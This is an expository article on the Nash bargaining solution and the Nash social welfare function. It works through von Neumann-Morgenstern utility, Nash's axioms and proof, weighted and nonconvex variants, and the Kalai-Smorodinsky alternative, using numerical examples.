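# The Nash bargaining solution and the Bernoulli-Nash social welfare function

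## Conflicting interests expressed as utilities

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one agreement when several parties could all gain by cooperating but want to cooperate on different terms. It picks the available agreement with the largest product of gains, where a party's gain is what the agreement is worth to that party minus what the party gets if talks fail. The mathematician John Nash worked out the rule for two people in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), with cases in mind such as a lone seller facing a lone buyer, trade between two states, or an employer negotiating with a union. The Bernoulli-Nash social welfare function, or Nash welfare, uses the same kind of product to rank the possible states of a society. It multiplies everyone's utilities, each measured from a zero point chosen for that person.

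Both rules multiply numbers that represent how strongly people prefer things. Much of the later argument over these rules concerns where the numbers come from and how much information they carry.

### Utility from choices between gambles

Suppose someone ranks three holidays: Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle, Cardiff best. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000. The ranking does not determine whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

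The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to explain a remedy that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. The person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that ends in either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent between the two options. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 3/4, which is also the expected utility of the lottery (the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, here 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

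The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok has to be 4. If u is the old scale, the new one is 4u + 1. In general, when the expected value of u represents a person's preferences between gambles, so does the expected value of au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function represents them in this way. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and degrees of different sizes but describe the same temperatures. The ratios between steps stay the same on every version of the holiday scale, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

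Not every set of preferences yields such a scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one exists exactly when the person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
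- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when she mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

The best-known violations of these axioms are violations of independence. The economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400. But the second choice differs from the first only in that the same 66 tickets no longer pay $2,400 in either option. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 34 × u($2,400) to exceed 33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function can fit both. Whether such people are making a mistake is still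 disputed. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility describes a particular kind of coherent chooser, and bargaining theory assumes that the parties are of that kind.

### Comparing one person's scale with another's

The holiday procedure involves only one person. Suppose two people rank the three cities alike and both become indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Their utilities can then be identical, even though the cities may range from unbearable to wonderful for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their choices between gambles don't reveal this difference, so we cannot tell from their utilities whether it does more good to send the first person to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok, or the other way round.

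An interpersonal comparison sets one person's welfare against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels ("Ann is at least as well off here as Ben is there") from comparisons of units ("Ann gains twice as much from the change as Ben loses"). It adds a third sort of statement, the zero comparison, which places a person above, at or below some meaningful zero. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility by itself supports none of these three. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 and adding 7 to Ben's still represents both people's preferences correctly, so a claim that is true before this change and false after it reflects only the choice of numbers.

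Interpersonal comparison is still possible, but the information has to come from something other than each person's own gambles. How easy it is to get depends on what welfare is. Comparisons are hard to justify if welfare is pleasure, since no one can feel another person's pleasure, and easier if it consists of objective things such as health or resources. *Cardinal Welfarism*, by the economist Moulin, gives everyday examples of both. Each resident's distance from a new public facility can be measured objectively on a common scale, and so, to a large extent, can a person's need for a vitamin, but a taste for cake or art cannot.

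One shortcut for making people's utilities comparable is to give everyone's worst outcome the value 0 and everyone's best the value 1, but this relies on a moral assumption that few people would accept in general. Someone who is fully content with cheap food then counts as exactly as well off eating it as someone who is satisfied only by caviar does when eating caviar.

### The bargaining problem

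Nash considered two people who can collaborate in more than one way, neither of whom can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. He acknowledged that these are severe idealisations.

An agreement here is any arrangement that the parties could jointly adopt. Each agreement gives every party some utility, so with two parties it corresponds to a point on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. The feasible set contains all the points the parties could reach by agreement. The disagreement point represents the utilities they get if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from an agreement is its utility from that agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point.

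A barter example of Nash's illustrates how these concepts are related. Bill owns five objects and Jack four, they have no money, and the utility of a collection is the sum of the utilities of its objects. Bill's possessions are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack, so the disagreement point is (12, 6). If Bill trades a book, worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack, for Jack's pen, worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, Bill's utility rises by 8 to 20 and Jack's by 3 to 9.

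They can do better still if Bill adds a whip and a ball and Jack adds a knife, since Bill then gains another 2 and Jack another 1. Exchanging only the book for the pen was therefore not Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no feasible alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off. Pareto optimality rules out this kind of waste, but that is all it does. Moulin points out that giving all the available resources to one person is typically Pareto optimal.

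Since the zero of each utility scale is arbitrary, Nash put it at the disagreement point. Each person's utility is then that person's gain. The units remain arbitrary, so stretching Bill's axis or Jack's doesn't change the situation.

Nine objects allow only 512 ways of dividing them, so the graph of the barter consists of scattered dots. Lotteries fill in the space between them. If one agreement gives utilities (a₁, b₁) and another gives (a₂, b₂), the parties can agree to let chance decide, with probability p for the first. Both value a lottery at its expected utility, so this one is worth p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂ to one party and p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂ to the other. As p runs from 0 to 1, these utilities trace the straight line between the two points. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This requires that the parties stick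 to the result of the draw and rank gambles by expected utility. Nash also assumed that the set is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge. Without compactness, a rule that selects the "highest" point by some measure could fail, because there might be an endless series of better points and no best one.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben can carry out Ann's plan or Ben's plan, but not both. If they cannot agree, they carry out neither.

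| Outcome | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's plan | 10 | 0 |
| Ben's plan | 0 | 4 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement point is (0, 0), so each person's utility equals their gain. Ann and Ben may also agree on a lottery. If Ann's plan comes up with probability p and Ben's with probability 1 − p, Ann's expected utility is a = 10p and Ben's is b = 4(1 − p). Eliminating p gives a/10 + b/4 = 1, or 2a + 5b = 20. Adding some chance of no deal moves the point towards (0, 0), so the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 4). The Pareto optimal points are those on the line 2a + 5b = 20, and Ann and Ben disagree only about which of these points to choose. Along this line, each extra unit of utility for Ann reduces Ben's utility by 0.4.

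Two familiar rules give very different answers. The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities. Along the line, this sum is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, which is largest at p = 1. The best outcome under this rule is therefore (10, 0), where Ann's plan is certain and Ben gets what he would have had with no deal.

Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. On this line the smaller utility is largest when the two are equal, so 10p = 4(1 − p) and p = 2/7. Each person then has an expected utility of 20/7, or about 2.86, and the total falls from 10 to about 5.71. Maximin is prominent in economics largely because of the philosopher John Rawls, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that his principle concerns primary goods, not utilities. Primary goods are things such as wealth, education and health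 that people need whatever else they want. Maximin ignores everybody except the worst-off, so among three people it treats utilities of (1, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 6) as equally good. A refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third.

The equality in (2.86, 2.86) holds only before the draw. Afterwards, one of the two has their plan and the other has nothing. Applied to the result of the draw, maximin ranks Ann's plan, Ben's plan and no deal equally, because the minimum utility is 0 in each case. Working with expected utilities is therefore a substantive choice. Nash made it openly, remarking that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

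Both rules also assume that Ann's 10 and Ben's 4 are on the same scale. If the only evidence is how each of them chooses between gambles, one can multiply Ben's utilities by 5 without changing any preference, so that his plan is worth 20 to him. Maximizing the sum then selects Ben's plan for certain, since 20 is more than 10 (any multiplier above 2.5 has this effect). Maximin now requires 10p = 20(1 − p), which gives Ann's plan a probability of 2/3, up from 2/7.

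Shifting the zero has a different effect. If one adds 4 to all of Ben's utilities, every total rises by 4, so the same option still maximizes the sum, but the maximin option changes again, to p = 4/7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the utilitarian sum needs comparable units but not comparable levels, while maximin needs comparable levels. Preferences over gambles alone don't make either units or levels comparable between people.

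### Picking an agreement and ranking states

A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible point. By a "solution" Nash meant a determination of how much satisfaction each person should expect to get from the situation. For Ann and Ben it would name one point on the line. It would not tell anyone whether (5, 2) is better than (2.5, 3), should neither be the point it names. (The Nash bargaining solution is not the Nash equilibrium, a separate idea of the same mathematician's: a situation in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the strategies of the others.)

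A social welfare function ranks all states by the utilities that people have in them. Moulin requires the ranking to be complete, so that it compares any two lists of utilities, and transitive, so that it has no cycles. The sum and maximin are both such rankings, and the choices above were the feasible points that each ranked highest. A ranking also covers infeasible states. Maximin ranks (3, 3) above everything that Ann and Ben can achieve, although 2 × 3 + 5 × 3 is 21, which puts the point just beyond their line.

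Any ranking gives a rule for choosing, which is to take the best feasible point each time. The reverse does not always hold, because a bargaining solution handles one problem at a time and its choices across different problems need not fit any single ranking. Bargainers can naturally measure utility from the outcome they get if they fail to agree. A society ranking its possible states has no such reference point, so if its rule depends on a zero point, somebody has to choose one and defend it.

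## The Nash bargaining solution and the axioms behind it

Take a feasible set and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂). Among the feasible points (u₁, u₂) that leave neither party below its disagreement utility, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The restriction to points where neither party loses is necessary because two losses also multiply to a positive number. Nash considered only situations in which some agreement benefits both parties, so the largest product is positive and each party gains something.

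If Ann and Ben carry out Ann's plan with probability p and Ben's otherwise, their expected gains are 10p and 4(1 − p), and the product is 40p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, so they should toss a fair coin, which gives them expected utilities of (5, 2).

| Chance of Ann's plan | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest sum) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 7.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 1/2 (Nash solution) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
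| 2/7 (maximin) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 8.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unlike the sum and maximin, the product gives the same answer whatever the unit of Ben's utility. Multiplying all his utilities by 5 changes the product to 200p(1 − p), which is still largest at p = 1/2. Adding 4 to all his utilities makes no difference either, because his disagreement utility also rises by 4 and his gains stay the same.

In the barter between Bill and Jack, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat under the rule, and gets the pen, toy and knife in return. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Nash found that this product is larger than that of any other trade or any lottery between trades.

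### The condition at the best point

At (5, 2), an extra 0.05 for Ann raises her gain by 1% and lowers Ben's by 0.02, which is also 1%. At (2.5, 3), the same change raises Ann's gain by 2% and lowers Ben's by only 0.67%, so the product rises if they move towards Ann's plan. Past (5, 2), Ben's percentage loss is larger than Ann's percentage gain, so the product falls.

In general, if the gains are a and b and they change by small amounts Δa and Δb, the product ab changes by about b·Δa + a·Δb. As a fraction of the product, that is Δa/a + Δb/b, the sum of the two percentage changes. At the best point on a smooth frontier, a small move therefore raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Percentages don't depend on the unit of measurement, so a change of scale doesn't affect the answer. Maximizing the product is also the same as maximizing ln a + ln b, since a small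 change in a logarithm is a percentage change.

The barter's frontier has corners, where the percentages need not balance exactly, but one can still check the solution object by object. Giving Jack the ball takes 2 from Bill, or 17% of his gain of 12, and brings Jack 1, or 20% of his gain of 5, so the ball should go to Jack. Giving Jack the box would reduce Bill's gain by 33% and bring Jack 20%, so Bill keeps it.

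The trade changes if Bill and Jack can also use money. Suppose their utilities in the barter are also dollar values. They should then choose a trade with the largest total gain, 18 dollars, and use a payment to split it equally. For example, Bill gives up only the book, receives the pen, toy and knife, and pays Jack 9 dollars. Nash pointed out that the rule always produces equal money profits when both parties' utilities are linear in money over the amounts at stake.

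The rule can also be shown on a graph. All the points with the same product k lie on the hyperbola ab = k. Raising k moves the curve away from the origin, and the Nash solution is the point where the curve only just touches the feasible set. The tangent to the hyperbola at (a, b) meets the axes at 2a and 2b, so the point of contact is halfway between these intercepts. Ann and Ben's frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 4), so their solution is its midpoint, (5, 2).

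Compactness guarantees that a point with the largest product exists, and convexity guarantees that there is only one. Suppose (2, 6) and (6, 2) tied for the largest product, at 12. A fair coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (4, 4), with a product of 16, so neither point had the largest product. The same argument rules out any tie. If (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are different points with the same product k, the midpoint's product is (2k + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)/4. The last two terms multiply to k² and are unequal, so their sum exceeds 2k, and the midpoint's product exceeds k.

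### Nash's four conditions

Nash listed conditions that any reasonable bargaining rule should meet, then proved that the only rule that meets them is to maximize the product of the two parties' gains. The conditions apply to a rule that returns exactly one point for every bargaining problem with a compact, convex feasible set in which both parties can gain.

The first axiom is Pareto optimality. Nash needed only a weak version, in which the rule never picks a point if another feasible point is better for both parties. He reasoned that each person wants as much utility from the bargain as possible, so two rational people wouldn't settle for an agreement that both could improve on.

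The symmetry axiom applies when the parties' positions are interchangeable. If (b, a) is feasible whenever (a, b) is, and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the rule must give both parties the same utility, since nothing in the problem could justify giving one of them more. Nash took this axiom to express equal bargaining skill.

Scale invariance requires that if we multiply one party's utilities by a positive number, that party's utility at the chosen point is multiplied by the same number and the agreement stays the same. This is required because a party's choices between gambles don't fix a unit of utility. Nash did not include this condition among his numbered ones, because he treated it as part of what a utility function is. Roth (1977) stated it as a separate axiom in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*.

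The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a rule picks some point from a feasible set, it must pick the same point from any subset that contains it and has the same disagreement point. Nash argued for this by imagining two people who already regard a certain bargain as fair. They should be willing to agree to ignore some of the other bargains, as long as the fair one stays available. They then face the smaller set, and the fair bargain should be the same as before.

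Suppose, for example, that a regulation limits the chance of choosing Ann's plan to 60%. The best Ann can hope for falls from 10 to 6, but the coin toss is still allowed, so the rule must still select (5, 2). Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, notes that this axiom has long been criticized for requiring the same choice even when shrinking the set shifts the balance of bargaining power.

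### Why only the product meets all four

Let the disagreement point be (0, 0), and let (A, B) be the feasible point whose coordinates have the largest product. The following steps show that any rule meeting the four conditions must pick (A, B).

1. Divide the first party's utilities by A and the second party's by B. The point (A, B) becomes (1, 1). Every product shrinks by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the largest product in the rescaled set, and that product is 1.
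2. The whole rescaled set lies on or below the line a + b = 2. Suppose it contained a point (x, y) with x + y greater than 2. By convexity, it would also contain the lottery that gives (x, y) with probability t and (1, 1) otherwise. The product at that lottery is 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1). When t is small enough, the t² term is negligible beside the t term, so the product exceeds 1. That contradicts step 1.
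3. The rescaled set is bounded, so a large enough square can enclose it. Draw the square with one side along the line a + b = 2 and centre it so that it is its own mirror image in the line a = b.
4. Treat the square as a bargaining problem. Symmetry requires the rule to pick a point with a = b. The furthest such point from the opposite side of the square is (1, 1), and it is better for both parties than the others, so Pareto optimality leaves only (1, 1).
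5. The rescaled set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule picks (1, 1) from the rescaled set as well.
6. Multiply the utilities by A and B again. By scale invariance, the rule picks (A, B) from the original set.

The product rule meets all four conditions. A point that is better for both parties has a larger product, so the rule never picks a point that both could improve on. If (a, b) is the best point in a symmetric set, then (b, a) is also in the set and has the same product, and since the best point is unique, a and b must be equal. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome remains best. The best point of a set is also the best point of any subset that contains it.

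For Ann and Ben, step 1 divides their utilities by 5 and 2, which turns their plans into (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rescaled triangle is symmetric, so the first three conditions give the answer. Independence is needed when rescaling doesn't make the problem symmetric. For example, the 60% limit cuts a corner off the set on Ann's side, so symmetry doesn't apply to it directly. Independence lets us take the answer from a larger, symmetric problem that Ann and Ben don't face.

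### Unequal bargaining weights

Symmetry is the easiest of the four conditions to give up, because real bargainers often differ in ways that the feasible set does not represent. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, arrived at a generalized product while extending Nash's theory to bargainers who lack information about each other. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, then described all the rules that satisfy Nash's axioms apart from symmetry. If both parties must gain, these rules maximize

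a^α × b^(1 − α)

for some fixed number α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 this is the ordinary Nash solution.

*Nash bargaining for log-convex problems* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2015) explains that a single test problem determines α. The parties divide one unit of utility, so a + b can be at most 1, and they get (0, 0) if they disagree. The amount the rule gives the first party is α. The rest of the argument runs much as in Nash's proof. One can rescale any other problem so that the point maximizing the weighted product is (α, 1 − α), and the whole set then lies on or below the line a + b = 1. Independence implies that the rule selects (α, 1 − α) in the rescaled problem, and scale invariance implies that it selects the corresponding point in the original problem.

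For Ann and Ben, the weighted product is largest when Ann's plan has probability α. If α is 3/4, Ann gets 7.5 and Ben gets 1. Giving Ann 1% more from there means giving Ben 3% less, and the gain and the loss are equal when weighted by 3/4 and 1/4.

Economists usually interpret α as bargaining power. Kalai's paper gives another interpretation, in which unequal weights reflect the number of people on each side. The weighted solutions are exactly the ones that result from applying the symmetric rule to replicated parties. If three people have Ann's interests and one has Ben's, the symmetric product is a × a × a × b. Maximizing a³b is the same as maximizing a^(3/4) × b^(1/4), so Ann's interests get a weight of 3/4.

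The weights make the theory easier to apply, but they also let it fit any division between Ann and Ben that gives both a gain, because every such division is the weighted solution for some α. The rule therefore excludes only the two ends of the frontier, among the points on it, unless the weights are set independently, for instance from the parties' relative patience. However, an α inferred from one negotiation can be used to predict the outcome of the next if the parties' relative power hasn't changed. In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) describe the weighted rule as the standard tool in models of how workers and firms find each other and agree on wages.

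Anbarci and Sun also derive the rule for one particular α, building on a result that Moulin proved in 1983 for equal weights. Moulin considers a hypothetical fair coin toss that decides which party dictates the outcome. The dictator takes the best feasible result and leaves the other party at the disagreement point. Moulin's condition is that each party should get at least its expected utility from this coin toss. This condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives together single out the Nash solution.

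The argument uses the touching line from the hyperbola picture. Every feasible point where nobody loses lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2A, 0) and (0, 2B). In that triangle the coin toss is worth (A, B), which is on the frontier, so no other point in the triangle gives both parties at least as much, and the rule must pick (A, B). By independence, it must also pick (A, B) from the original set. Anbarci and Sun replace the fair coin with one that makes the first party dictator with probability α, which gives the weighted solution for that α.

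### Deriving Pareto optimality

Nash assumed Pareto optimality, the condition that rational parties don't waste possible gains. Roth showed that this assumption is unnecessary. He derived the same unique rule from Nash's other three conditions and the requirement that both parties end up with more than their disagreement utility. He considered this requirement more elementary because it concerns each party separately, while Pareto optimality requires the two to coordinate.

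To see why waste is impossible, suppose a rule gave Ann and Ben (2.5, 1), half of what the coin toss gives them. Halving both parties' utility scales moves the corners of the triangle from (10, 0) and (0, 4) to (5, 0) and (0, 2). By scale invariance, the rule must now pick (1.25, 0.5). But the smaller triangle lies inside the original one and still contains (2.5, 1), so independence requires the rule to pick (2.5, 1) again, which contradicts scale invariance.

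Roth's general proof works the same way. If some point t is at least as good as the chosen point z for both parties, and better for one of them, he shrinks the two scales by the factors that move t onto z. This produces a contradiction unless z is (0, 0), which shrinking leaves unchanged. A rule that always returns the disagreement point satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and independence. Roth noted that excluding this one rule is enough, so the requirement that both parties always gain can be weakened further.

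This makes Nash's theorem less dependent on the assumption that negotiators avoid waste. It also shows how demanding scale invariance and independence are together. Anyone who thinks a reasonable account of bargaining should allow wasteful agreements has to reject one of them.

### More than two parties

With n parties, the rule maximizes the product of all n gains. The proof carries over once the best point becomes (1, 1, ..., 1) and the line a + b = 2 becomes the condition that the utilities add up to at most n. Roth's argument doesn't depend on the number of parties either. Everyone still has to consent. Nakamura defines the feasible set as what the parties can achieve by unanimous agreement, so the theory leaves out deals between two parties that exclude a third.

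Suppose Cleo joins Ann and Ben with a plan of her own, worth 6 to her and nothing to them, while their plans are worth nothing to her. If the three plans have chances p, q and r, the product is 10p × 4q × 6r, which is largest when each chance is 1/3. If Cleo wants Ann's plan instead, the product is proportional to p × p × (1 − p), and the chance of Ann's plan rises to 2/3.

The solution therefore depends on who counts as a party. The symmetric rule gives Ann and Cleo's plan a chance of 1/2 if they negotiate through one representative whose gain stands for both of theirs, and 2/3 if they negotiate separately. The axioms take the list of parties as given, so they don't determine whether, say, a union is one party or a thousand.

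### When the parties cannot use lotteries

Convexity came from the assumption that the parties can let chance decide between agreements. Qin and colleagues list reasons to doubt this assumption. A lottery can set the parties against each other once they know the result, and some economists consider lotteries impractical in negotiations between employers and workers. Without lotteries, feasible sets often have dents or gaps, for example when two firms with different production costs share a market.

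Without lotteries, more than one agreement can maximize the product of the parties' utilities. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, give an example with three agreements, worth (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), where the parties may also throw utility away. Each agreement has a product of 36. If lotteries were possible, an even chance of the first and last agreements would be worth (6, 8), and its product of 48 would be the only maximum.

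Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, showed that even without convexity, a rule that always returns a single point, gives every party a gain, and satisfies scale invariance and independence must always choose one of the points that maximize some weighted product. But the axioms no longer determine which one. In the example, with equal weights, they would permit a rule that selects any of the three points.

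Symmetry also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the only agreements are worth (9, 4) and (4, 9). The set is symmetric, but the parties can get equal utilities only if one of them throws away 5 units. Xu and Yoshihara therefore separate two ideas that Nash's condition combined. Anonymity means that if a rule accepts a point, it also accepts the point with the parties' positions exchanged, while equity requires equal gains. If a rule may return several points, then anonymity, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and a version of independence for sets of choices characterize the rule that returns all the points with the largest product, which in this example are both (9, 4) and (4, 9).

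Breaking the ties requires a further criterion. Xu and Yoshihara suggest comparing each party's utility with the most that party could get. In the three-way example, these maximums are 9 and 12, so at (6, 6) the parties get 2/3 and 1/2 of their maximums. At each of the other tied points, one party gets only 1/3, so this method selects (6, 6).

In 1996, John Conley and Simon Wilkie proposed finding the Nash solution as if lotteries were possible and then moving straight back towards the disagreement point until reaching something feasible. This always gives a single answer, but it can be a very poor one. Xu and Yoshihara apply the method to agreements worth (1, 36), (2, 18) and (36, 1). With lotteries, the solution would be (18.5, 18.5). Moving back from there leads to (2, 2), whose product is 4, compared with 36 for each of the three agreements.

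The Nash solution can be unique even when the feasible set isn't convex. Qin and colleagues showed that it is unique for every choice of weights exactly when the frontier, plotted in logarithms of the gains, bulges outwards everywhere and has no straight sloping stretches. Suppose two people divide a cake and each values a share s at s². Without lotteries, an equal division is worth (1/4, 1/4), which lies below the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the set isn't convex. But it meets the logarithmic condition, and the equal division is the only one with the largest product of gains. For problems outside the class that meets this condition, the product can still be maximized, but Nash's axioms no longer determine a single rule for a given set of weights.

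### Dividing 100 dollars

Cora and Dan can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise they get nothing. Cora's utility is the number of dollars she receives, and Dan's is the square root of the number he receives. Dan is therefore risk-averse. He is indifferent between 25 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, because both give him an expected utility of 5. Cora values the same gamble as much as 50 dollars for certain.

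If Cora receives x dollars, the product of gains is x × √(100 − x). The product is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when 2(100 − x) = x, so Cora receives about $66.67 and Dan $33.33. The product is then about 385, compared with 354 for an equal division. At this point, moving one dollar between them changes each person's utility by about 1.5%. A dollar is 1.5% of Cora's money and 3% of Dan's, but Dan's utility is the square root of his money, so a 3% change in his money changes his utility by only about 1.5%.

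If Dan's utility is his money raised to another power r below 1, his share is 100r/(1 + r) dollars. With r = 0.1, he gets only about 9 dollars. The square root gives the same division of the dollars as weights of 1/3 for Dan and 2/3 for Cora would if both had linear utilities. An observer who saw only the division could not tell whether Dan was cautious or had less bargaining power.

This is plausible as a prediction. Suppose Dan insists on an equal division and Cora insists on 66.7 dollars, and insisting might make the talks fail. Dan would accept up to an 18% risk of failure to get 50 dollars rather than 33.3, while Cora would accept up to 25% to get 66.7 dollars rather than 50. Since Cora would accept a greater risk, one would expect Dan to give way.

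The division is much harder to defend as fair. Dan's utility curve might flatten because he is poor and the first few dollars pay for his food. The usual reasons for helping people in need would then favour giving him more than half, but the rule gives him a third. His utility function describes only how he chooses between gambles, and the product of gains uses no other information about him. Equal treatment in Nash's sense takes the bargainers' attitudes to risk as given, so it can leave them with very unequal amounts of money.

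But a more risk-averse party can do better when the agreements are themselves risky, as Roth and Rothblum (1982) proved in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose Dan owns 40 dollars and must put all of it into a joint venture with Cora. The venture has an even chance of returning 350 dollars, and otherwise the money is lost. They negotiate only over how to split the 350. If Dan's utility were linear in money, the Nash solution would give him 215 dollars. With the square root as his utility, he gets 250. His risk aversion makes the venture less attractive compared with keeping his 40 dollars, so Cora has to offer him more to take part.

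## Disputed axioms and rival bargaining solutions

Critics of the Nash solution have mostly attacked independence of irrelevant alternatives and scale invariance, rather than its other two conditions, Pareto optimality and symmetry. For each disputed condition, there is a well-known rival rule that drops it, and these rivals can recommend very different agreements for Ann and Ben.

### A cap on Ann's plan

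Suppose a regulation caps the chance of Ann's plan at 50%, instead of 60% as in the earlier example. The Nash solution is still (5, 2). But Ann can now gain at most 5, while Ben can still gain up to 4, so the solution gives Ann her maximum and Ben only half of his.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that responds to such changes. A party's best gain is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction, t, of their best gains, with t as large as possible. Without the cap, the best gains are 10 for Ann and 4 for Ben, t is 1/2, and the rule selects the same coin toss as Nash's. With the cap, Ann's best gain is 5, so the agreement is worth 5t to her and 4t to Ben. On the line 2a + 5b = 20 this means 10t + 20t = 20, so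 t is 2/3 and the agreement is worth about (3.33, 2.67). Ann's plan then has only a 1/3 chance of being chosen.

The point that gives both parties their best gains at once, here (5, 4), is usually not feasible. The solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point towards (5, 4).

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, give an everyday example in favor of letting unchosen options affect the outcome. Two diners must order the same dish to get a club discount. One likes steak best, then roast beef, then shrimp, and the other ranks them in reverse. If the waiter offers only steak and roast beef, the diners might well settle on steak. If he then remembers the shrimp, roast beef becomes the natural compromise, although nobody orders the shrimp. A person dining alone would have no reason to switch from steak to roast beef on hearing about shrimp.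 With two diners, adding shrimp makes it clear how much the second one gives up by eating steak.

### When better options lead to a worse result

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a form of monotonicity. It applies when an old and a new problem have the same disagreement point and the same best gain for the first party. If, for every demand by the first party, the most the second party could get is at least as high in the new problem as in the old, then the second party should end up with at least as much in the new problem. The same holds with the parties exchanged.

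The Nash solution violates this. Let the disagreement point be (0, 0), and let the parties choose among (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and lotteries between them. The problem is symmetric, so the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose they can also reach (1, 0.7). The frontier becomes the line b = 1 − 0.3a from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), which lies above the old frontier except at (0, 1). If the first party gets 0.75, for example, the second can now get 0.775 instead of 0.75. But the product of their payoffs, a(1 − 0.3a), rises until a reaches 1, so the Nash solution is (1, 0.7). The second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though its options have improved.

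Each party's best possible gain is still 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts, about 0.77 each, and both benefit from the change. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes the difference between the two solutions as a general tendency. The Nash solution responds more strongly to one party's advantage, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives equal shares to parties who could each have gained at most 1.

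A defender of Nash can answer that the rate at which one party's gain trades against the other's has also changed. In the old problem, each further unit for the first party beyond (0.75, 0.75) reduced the second party's gain by 3 units. In the new one, it reduces it by 0.3. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises the first party's gain by 30% and lowers the second party's by 9%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores this exchange rate. Once the best gains are fixed, it depends only on where one line crosses the frontier.

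Monotonicity and Nash's other three conditions leave no other rule, provided the parties can throw utility away. The argument is shorter than Nash's:

1. Rescale the utilities so that both best gains are 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then the point (t, t) furthest out on the diagonal.
2. Consider a smaller problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (t, t) and lotteries between them. It is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to pick (t, t).
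3. The real feasible set contains this smaller one, and both best gains are still 1. By monotonicity, each party gets at least t in the real problem.
4. No other feasible point gives both parties at least t, so the rule picks (t, t).

Since a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is always possible, t is at least 1/2. The solution therefore also meets Moulin's condition about the coin toss for dictator.

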